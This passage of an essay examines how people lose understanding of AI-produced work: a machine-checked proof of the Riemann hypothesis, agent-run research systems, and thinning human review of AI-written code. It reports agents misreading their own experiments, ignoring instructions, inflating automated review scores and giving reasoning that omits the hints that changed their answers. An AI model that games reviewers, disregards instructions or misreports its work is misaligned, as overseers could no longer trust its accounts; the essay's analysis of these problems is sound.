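2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves the intended statement. Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
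4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

None of this required anyone to read the 17 million lines, only the statement being proved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to make Claude's task easier.

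In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check, which found that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because an author could otherwise add an unproved assumption as an extra axiom. Although it may seem circular that Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the scripts are public and other people reached the same result on their own machines.

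On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted it. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Most of the original length was evidently unnecessary, as Alpöge had suspected in commenting "I bet most is unnecessary in the end" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

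A long proof can still be understandable. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but it follows a human account of the argument from 1995, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains. Anyone with the training can read that account to learn why the theorem is true. The Riemann hypothesis has no such account, so mathematicians have to write one themselves.

### What mathematicians can explain so far

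They already have a clear outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the proof, divides the argument into three steps, roughly as follows.

1. Take a weighted total over the prime numbers and their powers up to *x*, and subtract its expected growth. The proof combines several such totals and puts a ceiling on the result. The ceiling is *x* to a power just above 1/2, and it holds throughout long stretches of numbers that occur arbitrarily far out.
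2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would create a wave in the total that eventually rose through the ceiling. No such zero can therefore exist.
3. The zeros that matter come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. If there are none to the right of it, there are none to the left.

The second step rules out a zero with real part 0.6, for example, because the height of its wave would grow roughly like *x*^0.6. When *x* is 10^100, that is about 10^60, but a ceiling of *x*^0.51 is only 10^51. The same reasoning excludes any other real part above 1/2, because the proof can bring the ceiling's exponent as close to 1/2 as necessary.

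The last two steps use well-understood methods, and the hard part is proving the ceiling. For that, the proof uses chains of about √*x* theta lifts (operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another) and results from several other parts of number theory. For *x* = 10^100, a single chain would contain about 10^50 lifts.

Human accounts are much less detailed at this point. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality of this kind. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. People can therefore explain how the bound leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but they still rely largely on Lean for the bound itself. McBurnett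 reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in the first week, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

All of this work dates from the first two weeks, so the gap may close quickly. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

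Mathematicians want an explanation of the proof because they hoped it would give them new ideas for other problems. They had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and had written hundreds of papers about what would follow from it. Williams wrote four days after the release that the proof was too long, broad and rough to tell whether it contained any such ideas. The mathematicians who decoded the hypercube program faced a similar question, but they had only one program to study and needed only days.

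AI proofs are not always this hard to explain. In 2026 the mathematician Sang-il Oum wrote an exposition of OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that if a network stays connected when any single link is cut, it has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Other mathematicians can learn an AI system's argument from a human exposition like this, as they would learn any other proof.

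### Why a correct proof can still disappoint

Mathematicians had a milder version of this experience when Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by computer, and many were uneasy about the proof. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true, and that their unease had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof. The theorem now has a formal proof, which settles any remaining doubts about correctness, but checking a long list of cases more rigorously doesn't help people understand the theorem.

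The number theorist Brian Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release the Riemann proof without fully understanding it. Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. In his view, Conrad's attitude comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, whereas now it can exist without that understanding.

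Calegari seems right about the release. Withholding the proof would not have helped anyone understand it, and within five days of its publication other people had made it far shorter. But Conrad's complaint has some force as a worry about incentives. Mathematicians give most credit to whoever proves a theorem first. This made sense when a new proof nearly always meant somebody had understood something new. In the terms used for optimizers, proofs were a good metric for understanding, but AI systems can now score well on that metric without anyone understanding anything new.

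Williamson told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that such developments force mathematicians to be honest about what they do and value. If proof no longer stands in for understanding, they will have to reward understanding directly. In another lecture at the congress, which McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao proposed that mathematicians put less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining proofs, refereeing them and finding the right proof of a result to replace the first one.

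### Verified findings and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, apply a similar idea to science as a whole. They deliberately assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument won't expire as AI improves. Even then, they argue, one indispensable aim of science is lasting human understanding, held collectively and passed on to new researchers. They divide this understanding into three dimensions:

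- *comprehension*, the ability to explain a finding's claims, assumptions, methods and limitations;
- *critical assessment*, the ability to challenge a finding and reject it if necessary;
- *capability retention*, the community's ability to keep using the skills it needs without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to erode critical assessment and capability retention most readily, while comprehension often remains feasible. The Riemann proof is unusual because comprehension is what people mostly lack. Critical assessment is strong, at least for correctness, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks without trusting Claude. It is too early to judge capability retention, but mathematicians are already using AI to write the explanations as well as the proofs.

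They propose that the scientific record should label some findings as verified but not yet understood. Researchers would give priority to explaining these findings, but society could use them immediately, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, suggest a compatible practice for information theory papers, which would report separately how people verified a result and how they turned it into an explanation. The Riemann proof would have received the highest grade for verification the day after its release, when people had barely begun to explain it.

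One objection to this emphasis on understanding is that scientists have always depended on experts. A physicist, for example, may use a theorem without having followed its proof. Heidari and Mohseni reply that someone in the community does understand the proof, and others can question that person and hold them accountable. If no human understands an AI system's output, the gap in understanding extends to the whole community.

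This reply is good if the aim is understanding, but weaker if the aim is to know what is true. People question experts partly because human proofs can contain hidden errors, and formal checking removes most of that reason. For example, Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for prime numbers always gives the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Anyone who uses the test can now rely on it completely, even if nobody understands the proof. Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, so the remaining dispute is over how much understanding is worth beyond that.

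Tian and Narayanan give a more practical reason to value it. In information theory, engineers often need to adapt the construction behind a theorem to the constraints of a real communication system. They can't work out how to do this just from knowing that the theorem is true.

Another objection is that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does, and science has coped. Heidari and Mohseni answer that understanding is a matter of degree, and that their principle does not require every scientist to understand everything. Their answer is reasonable, but it doesn't give a community any way to tell when it has lost too much understanding.

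A better answer distinguishes understanding that most people have given up from understanding that nobody ever had. Textbooks explain the methods in statistical software, so a researcher who doubts a result can look them up or ask a statistician. Mathematicians accept the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, though a commenter on Calegari's post pointed out that no one understands all of it. Different people understood different parts, which fits Heidari and Mohseni's idea of collective understanding. Nobody has ever understood the hardest part of the Riemann proof in this way, so someone who doubts it has nobody to ask and no book to consult.

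This problem may be temporary for a famous theorem that hundreds of mathematicians want to study. It will be harder to solve if AI systems produce proofs faster than people can explain them. Few of OpenAI's 722 papers will attract as much attention as the Riemann hypothesis, and many verified results could stay unexplained because nobody has the time.

### When the specification is the part to read

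For most software, an unexplained proof is much less of a loss. A programmer with a proof that a library cannot crash in a certain way seldom needs insight from it. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem. For some libraries, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

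For proofs, this strongly supports the view that good checks make reading unnecessary. But people still need to read the specifications, which are easy to misread. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Someone who summarized this as "the library is safe" would miss that the theorem doesn't cover multithreaded programs, inputs above the size limit, or programs that return a wrong answer without crashing.

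Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant long before anyone proved it, and they needed to check only one formal version. Each software library needs its own specification, which may have to change when the library does. Only a few people may know the library well enough to notice what the specification is missing.

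## Research carried out and written up by agents

Proving a theorem about a software library requires a written description of what the library should do. Most research starts from a much vaguer question. A researcher who asks why one training method beats another has no evaluator that can accept or reject the answer, and has to judge whether the comparison was fair and what the results mean. AI agents now make some of these judgments, and some systems leave far more of them to the agent than others do. Comparing these systems may show how much can be left to agents before people stop understanding the work.

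In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) treats algorithmic tools and semi-autonomous research assistants as different in kind. In practice, many systems fall between the two, and the simplest of these closely resemble AlphaEvolve.

### One agent, one script and one score

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, described "autoresearch", in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. According to Garry's List, a website that covered the project, the system consists of three files. One prepares the data and never changes. Another holds the model and its training code, about 630 lines, which the agent can edit freely. A person steers the research by writing instructions in ordinary language in the third.

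1. The agent reads the instructions and the training script.
2. It decides on a change and edits the script.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. It reads off the validation score and the memory used.
5. If the score has improved, the change stays and becomes part of the new baseline. Otherwise the script goes back to how it was.
6. If the run crashed, the agent reads the end of the error log and attempts a repair. After a couple of failures it moves on.

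The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that was not in its training data. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits, so a lower score is better.

In one published run, the agent carried out 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. One change halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes between updates, and the agent noted "more steps" as the reason. Training always stops after five minutes, so smaller batches let the model update more often. Fortune (2026) reports a longer run of 700 experiments over two days, which produced 20 improvements. Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a somewhat larger model, and it trained 11% faster. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, on code that Karpathy had already spent months tuning. One problem the agent found was a missing multiplier, which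 had made the model's attention too diffuse.

A person can learn a good deal from such a log, which also records the failures. Twenty edits to a short script are quick to read, and Karpathy now knows about the multiplier. After another session, the agent posted a report on GitHub that listed its best changes, the earlier findings it had confirmed, and its dead ends, which human researchers seldom publish. The report also gave the improvement in the score, from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

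The log is less useful for explaining why the changes worked. It is plausible that smaller batches helped by allowing more training steps, but the loop never tested this. A researcher could test it by training with the smaller batch for the old number of steps and checking whether the gain disappeared. The agent has no reason to run that experiment, because it would not lower the score.

A few of the kept changes may also be flukes, since scores vary a little by chance. Suppose the agent tried 82 changes that made no difference. The first would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the next a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. On average, the agent would keep 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/83, or about four, of these changes. The real search kept 15, so most of them probably helped, but the score alone can't show which. Karpathy's test on a larger model was a good check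 on the 20 changes from the longer run as a group.

Here the agent has taken over one judgment, which is what to try next. If it guesses badly, Karpathy loses five minutes of computing.

### Letting the agent design its own tests

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that resembles AlphaEvolve, but its agent can also write and run its own experiments between official evaluations. In one task, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to pack them into as few bins as possible. The evaluator scores each program on 100 sequences of items that the agent never sees. The agent can make up its own sequences, see where a program wastes space and revise it before submitting. It decides what to investigate and can run up to ten experiments per submission.

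To test whether the experiments helped, Peng and colleagues also ran the same system without them. With all three language models they tried, the version with experiments produced better packing programs and better factory scheduling rules, both on the hidden cases and on new ones. It also recovered the correct form of more equations in a set of twelve problems where the task was to find the formula behind some data.

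An agent that designs experiments can draw the wrong conclusion from them, and nobody reads the experiments as they happen. But in this system a wrong conclusion usually leads to a worse program, which gets a worse score. Peng and colleagues still had to hide most of the evaluator's raw output from the agent, because a program could otherwise have used error messages to leak information about the hidden cases. With that protection, a person has good grounds for trusting the result without reading the experiments.

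### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist does much more of the research itself. Chris Lu and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced it in 2024 and published it in its final form in 2026. In the original version, people supply a broad topic and some working code. The system then proposes ideas, searches the literature to see whether they are new, edits the code, runs experiments, plots the results and writes a paper. An automated reviewer scores the paper by the guidelines of a major AI conference.

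A paper written by agents costs about $15, according to *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of such systems by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026). In 2025, a later version of one system produced a paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kong and colleagues report that these systems still do not consistently meet the standards of major conferences. But they already write papers quickly, and one called FARS produced 100 in 228 hours.

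These papers are among the most readable artifacts discussed so far. They are in English, with charts, and a competent reader can follow every paragraph. The difficulty is that a paper is a short account of a long series of decisions, and the reader sees only what the writer chose to include. Some of the most important decisions are these:

- *What to compare with.* Suppose a new method gets 84% of test questions right. The old method gets 80% with its standard settings and 85% after careful tuning. The paper can report a gain of four points or a loss of one.
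- *Which runs to drop.* If ten runs of the same method score anywhere from 78% to 84%, a paper that mentions only the best run contains no false number and is still misleading.
- *What the result means.* A method might win because the idea behind it is good, or because it happened to train for longer.
- *What to report.* The agent may have tried four ideas before this one, and a reader who knew that would be less impressed by a narrow win.

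Human researchers also get all of these wrong, sometimes on purpose. But a human author can usually answer questions about them, and a supervisor who was there will remember some of what happened.

An automated reviewer that reads only the paper is likely to miss what any other reader would miss. Kong and colleagues describe automated reviews as coherent but often lenient or easy to manipulate. They also mention ARIS, a system that ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed claims it could not support, and raised its draft's review score from 5.0 to 7.5. Removing unsupported claims improves a paper, but a system that optimizes for the review score can also raise it by making the paper look more careful than the research was.

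### Faults that do not show in the paper

Several groups have looked for faults in research done by agents. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the original AI Scientist in 2025 and found that about 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, and some of the others gave flawed or misleading results. It also presented well-known techniques as new. Many of these mistakes were easy to spot, and newer models make fewer of them.

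In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah looked for four less visible faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and picking the best-looking result after the fact. They tested two open-source systems, one of them a later version of The AI Scientist, on an artificial pattern-recognition task and found several of these faults, with varying severity. An auditor with the logs and code could detect them far more reliably than one with only the finished paper, which is all that readers normally see. Kong and colleagues similarly conclude from their wider survey that more automation can hide failures without removing them, for example when code runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm.

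A more recent study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, gave agents open-ended questions that human experts had already spent months on. The questions came from two unpublished AI papers, whose authors wrote down their main research questions for the study. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. The original authors reviewed the two papers the agents produced and firmly rejected both.

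The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents proposed some research directions that impressed the experts, but quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring, and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

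Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, and that the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. They add that some of the team are known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress. They also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into an early view. A reader pointed out in the comments that the results depend on both the model and the software around it.

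The study is still useful for estimating how long it takes to understand agent-run research once it is finished. The team spent roughly fifty hours on each paper. At that rate, one person would need about two and a half working years to go through the 100 papers that FARS wrote in nine and a half days. An ordinary reader wouldn't need to be so thorough, but even a tenth of that time is longer than FARS took to write the papers.

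### Delegated research inside the laboratories

Leading AI companies use agents in a less extreme way. A researcher gives an agent a task, lets it work for a while, and then looks at the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete such tasks without human help.

| Delegated work at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
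| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed what they delegated over this period, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Success varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

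A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the failures look like. A crashed program does the researcher very little harm, but a confident report that a training run is healthy when it isn't could do a great deal. Agents check runs well enough that a busy researcher might reasonably stop looking at the runs directly.

The agents of an average OpenAI researcher do 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per day, about eleven times as much as before. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only following them would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. On average, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the day's peak.

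In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but if Naur was right that the theory of a program exists in its programmers' minds, a team that gave up 40% of its members would lose part of what it knows.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research and development is done by AI and how well people can oversee the agents doing it. The share of this work that Claude "leads", doing most of a task under a person's supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Leading is the second-highest level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached the highest level, full autonomy.

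*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. The 26% is therefore partly Claude's assessment of its own role. That does not make it wrong, but it is an odd thing for a company to rely on if the question is how well its people understand their own research.

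The supervision can be fairly thin. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer can decide well by asking what else might have caused the fault and whether the test would have detected it, but simply saying yes would also count as supervision.

Anthropic also has automatic monitors, which in August checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors review finished work and flag about 100,000 conversations a week, of which the 50 or so most urgent go to a person. This is close to what Drexler meant when he argued that people could control systems from outside. But the monitors that block actions look for dangerous ones, so they would probably let a badly chosen baseline through.

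Outsiders know even less. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and judged that AI assistance probably explains most of a recent speed-up in the company's progress. Anthropic then redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to read it.

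The next step would be to let agents choose the tasks as well. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a stage at which Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands run at once, and people step in only for exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying that Anthropic is one stage short of this and "pushing toward" it.

### An error that became a finding

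Epoch AI has tested agents on its staff's work, including planning studies, analysing data and designing charts. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment to see how well some other models performed, but it set the token budget (the maximum amount of text each model may produce) too low. As a result, 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

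All of this was easy to read. The budget was a single setting, and anyone who looked at a few of the empty runs would have wondered whether the models had been cut off. A test of the code would have passed, because the code did what it was written to do. The agent's only mistake was in how it interpreted the result. Someone who received only the conclusion would have believed something false about the models and had no particular reason to doubt it.

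Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two on its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a bad sign for any plan to have models review each other's research.

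These results come from one organization's tasks, and the models are improving. Epoch has already dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and it now partly automates charting in its daily work. A person can also check a chart at a glance.

### What autonomy adds

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, writes that researchers are already becoming less able, and less willing, to take "true ownership" of work that models drive, and admits to barely looking at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are only two people's impressions, and the findings from OpenAI's own interviews are mixed. Researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6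 Astra that they were asked about, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of what Selsam describes might happen with any tool that produced so much so quickly, whether or not it was autonomous. The systems in this section differ in what they leave to people, so comparing them helps to separate the effects of autonomy from those of speed and volume.

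| System | Who sets the question | Who chooses what to try | What decides whether it worked | Who interprets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | People | A language model and a fixed search procedure | A fixed score | People |
| Autoresearch | A person | The agent | A fixed score | The agent in part, then a person |
| AgenticEvolve | People | The agent, using its own experiments | A fixed score on hidden cases | People |
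| Agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues | Human experts | The agent | The agent | The agent, then expert reviewers |
| The AI Scientist | The agent, within a topic people choose | The agent | The agent | The agent and an automated reviewer |

People can lose understanding of what is built even without an agent. If autoresearch were replaced with a much simpler program that worked through a list of 700 settings, trained a model with each and kept the best, nobody would read the 700 logs or know why the winning settings won. A researcher who always used the program might also never develop a feel for how training behaves, which Karpathy presumably has because he spent years tuning by hand. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve also left most of its programs unread.

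But the researcher could still say exactly which settings the simple program had tried, in what order, and that it kept whatever scored best. Anyone who doubted the result would know what to check. With the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the most important events were decisions to abandon an idea, and no one could have listed those in advance. A simple program would not have dropped a promising direction on the first day because of a test on bad data. A person could also have given it the wrong token budget, but it would then have returned a table with 22% of the answers missing and left someone to explain the gap.

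People would lose some understanding even if agents never became autonomous, because of the volume of work and their own lack of practice. Autonomy adds a kind of loss that is much harder to notice. When autoresearch makes a poor choice, the score usually fails to improve and the change is discarded, but an agent's misreading of its own experiment may not make any metric worse.

The two causes also reinforce each other. A researcher with one agent could go through its decisions in the evening and ask about the doubtful ones. A researcher with several agents running all day has to choose which decisions to look at, and will probably ask an agent to help. Reviewers face a similar problem with AI-written code.

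### Whether agents can explain their own work

Agents could also make research easier to understand, partly because of the logs that Chan and colleagues mention. Agents can answer questions at any hour without getting defensive. Karpathy's agent listed its dead ends without repeated requests. Kirgis and colleagues spent a hundred hours on two projects, but they could at least reconstruct why the agents had abandoned an idea. With human researchers, much of that reasoning would have happened in conversation or in someone's head.

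A log can be more trustworthy than an explanation. If ordinary software keeps the log automatically, a failed run stays in the record however the agent judges it. A language model writes the explanation, which can be fluent but wrong. GPT-6 Astra's account of the missing answers and the note "more steps" were both explanations. The note may well be right, but nobody had tested it.

There is some direct evidence that models' explanations can leave out the real reasons for what they did. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39% of the time. Both models are far behind current ones, and answering a quiz question is very different from running a study for six days. But the result is a good reason not to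 assume that an agent's account of its choices is complete.

People can often avoid the question of faithfulness by testing the explanation. If smaller batches help because they allow more steps, the advantage should shrink when the number of steps is held fixed. If models fail to answer because they lack the ability, they should still fail with a larger token budget. An agent can run either experiment in minutes, but someone has to think to ask for it. Knowing to ask is a large part of understanding this work, and comprehension audits would try to find out whether the people responsible can do it.

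Replication can help in a similar way, depending on what is repeated. Running GPT-6 Astra's code again would reproduce the missing answers and seem to confirm the finding. A second agent given only the question would have to design its own experiment, and might choose a sensible budget and get a different result. Two copies of the same model could still share a blind spot, so a different model or a person would be better.

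The mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, with summaries of the model's reasoning, are an encouraging example of how publication can lead to corrections. The day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A reader can point to a sign error in mathematics, but whether a baseline was poorly chosen is more a matter of opinion, and an agent can respond to that criticism without changing anything important.

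In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents used AI tools to review their own drafts, and these reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. A person who had read the reviews during those six days could have told them to try something else.

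## Code review as the volume of AI-written code rises

Software teams have long reviewed code before relying on it. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed and usually gives a reason for them. A colleague reads it, comments on particular lines, and either approves it or asks for revisions. Once the change is approved, someone merges it.

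Reviewers look for faults, but they also learn from the code they read. Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that teams have used review to share knowledge of the code, build a sense of joint ownership and show junior engineers how experienced ones think. In Naur's terms, review is one way programmers can learn the theory of a program that others wrote. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed an engineer for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* who called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

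A typical pull request is a few hundred lines in a language everyone on the team knows, so a reviewer with enough time can follow nearly all of it. If people stop understanding the code, it is probably because there is too much of it to review.

### Three times as much code to read

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that, over one year, significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9% and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in changes.

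Together, these figures imply about 2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1 times as many lines per developer. Suppose a developer used to submit 20 changes a month of 100 lines each, and colleagues spent ten hours reading them, or 18 seconds per line. The same developer would now submit about 30 changes of 206 lines each, and ten hours of reading would allow less than six seconds per line.

This assumes that both increases apply to roughly the same changes and that review time has stayed fixed, which Meta doesn't report. Lines also differ in how much attention they need. Deleting 500 lines of unused code is usually safer than altering five lines that handle payments. Some changes have also waited longer for review instead of being reviewed faster. Adams and colleagues write that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, though they give no figure, and that some large groups had thousands of changes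 waiting.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But quantity still matters for reviewers, because useless lines also take time to read. Anthropic warns that if people can't review code as fast as Claude generates it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

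A code review bottleneck is frustrating for a company, but it means that people are still reading the code. They lose understanding when the company clears the queue by having them read less. Programmers are unlikely to welcome more review work, since Houck's earlier research found that they would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on it.

### Fewer comments per line in open-source AI projects

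Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that people were reading code less in the public projects of 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author had left a formal review, and ignored reviews by bots. The comment rates below cover only reviewed changes.

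| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The review rate for changes without detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when projects were weighted by number of regular contributors instead of number of pull requests. The lower rate may come mainly from projects where few people produce many changes, rather than from a general habit of accepting AI-written code without review.

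The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, or more than three a day. Bodkin and colleagues selected them by volume alone, so some may not use AI at all. The drop to 20% also partly reflects which projects were in the sample. Among projects that were active throughout, the rate for these accounts was 44% in June 2026, not far below its level in early 2024.

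Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, and much of the drop came from longer changes. The monthly totals imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell from 1.45 to 1.1.

Comments fell almost as much on changes without detected AI use. Many of these changes may have involved AI anyway, because detection relied on traces such as the credit line that some coding tools add automatically, and so missed code pasted in from a chatbot. Reviewers with a long queue may also give less attention to everything in it. Or the extra lines may have needed little comment, since the count includes generated files and code copied from other projects. The data can't separate these explanations, and in the last one AI is only part of the cause.

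Comments are also only a proxy for understanding. A reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say, or leave three remarks about variable names without noticing that the design is wrong. If authors use AI tools to fix small mistakes before submitting, careful reviewers will have less to comment on. Bodkin and colleagues treat a falling comment rate as a reason to investigate a team and would use an oral examination to find out what its members understand.

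### What reviewers say they understand

Survey questions address understanding more directly, but the answers depend on people judging it accurately. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for software managers. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe their human reviewers are overwhelmed.

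In the survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. While 82% said that developers still read most or all AI-written code before merging it, only 26% were very confident that they understood such code as thoroughly as code written by people. When asked how well they understood AI-written code, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

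Understanding the intent of a change without every detail may be enough, and many people may have reviewed code this way before AI. It is more worrying that 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, because a team with limited attention can manage if it knows where to focus.

Newman and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the fourth was an intern there. Only about 9% of the people they contacted responded. Among respondents who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said it is now more common for them to review code less thoroughly than they would like, and 19% said it is less common.

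Among respondents, 49% also said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain or justify their own changes, while 26% said it had become less common. One reviewer described asking why an author hadn't done something differently and hearing, "AI just did this and I left it like that." In ordinary review, the author understands the change and the reviewer checks that understanding. If the author hasn't read the change, the reviewer may be the only person who could come to understand it, and has less time to do so. Reviewers used to read less closely when they trusted the author, but one participant said every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get.

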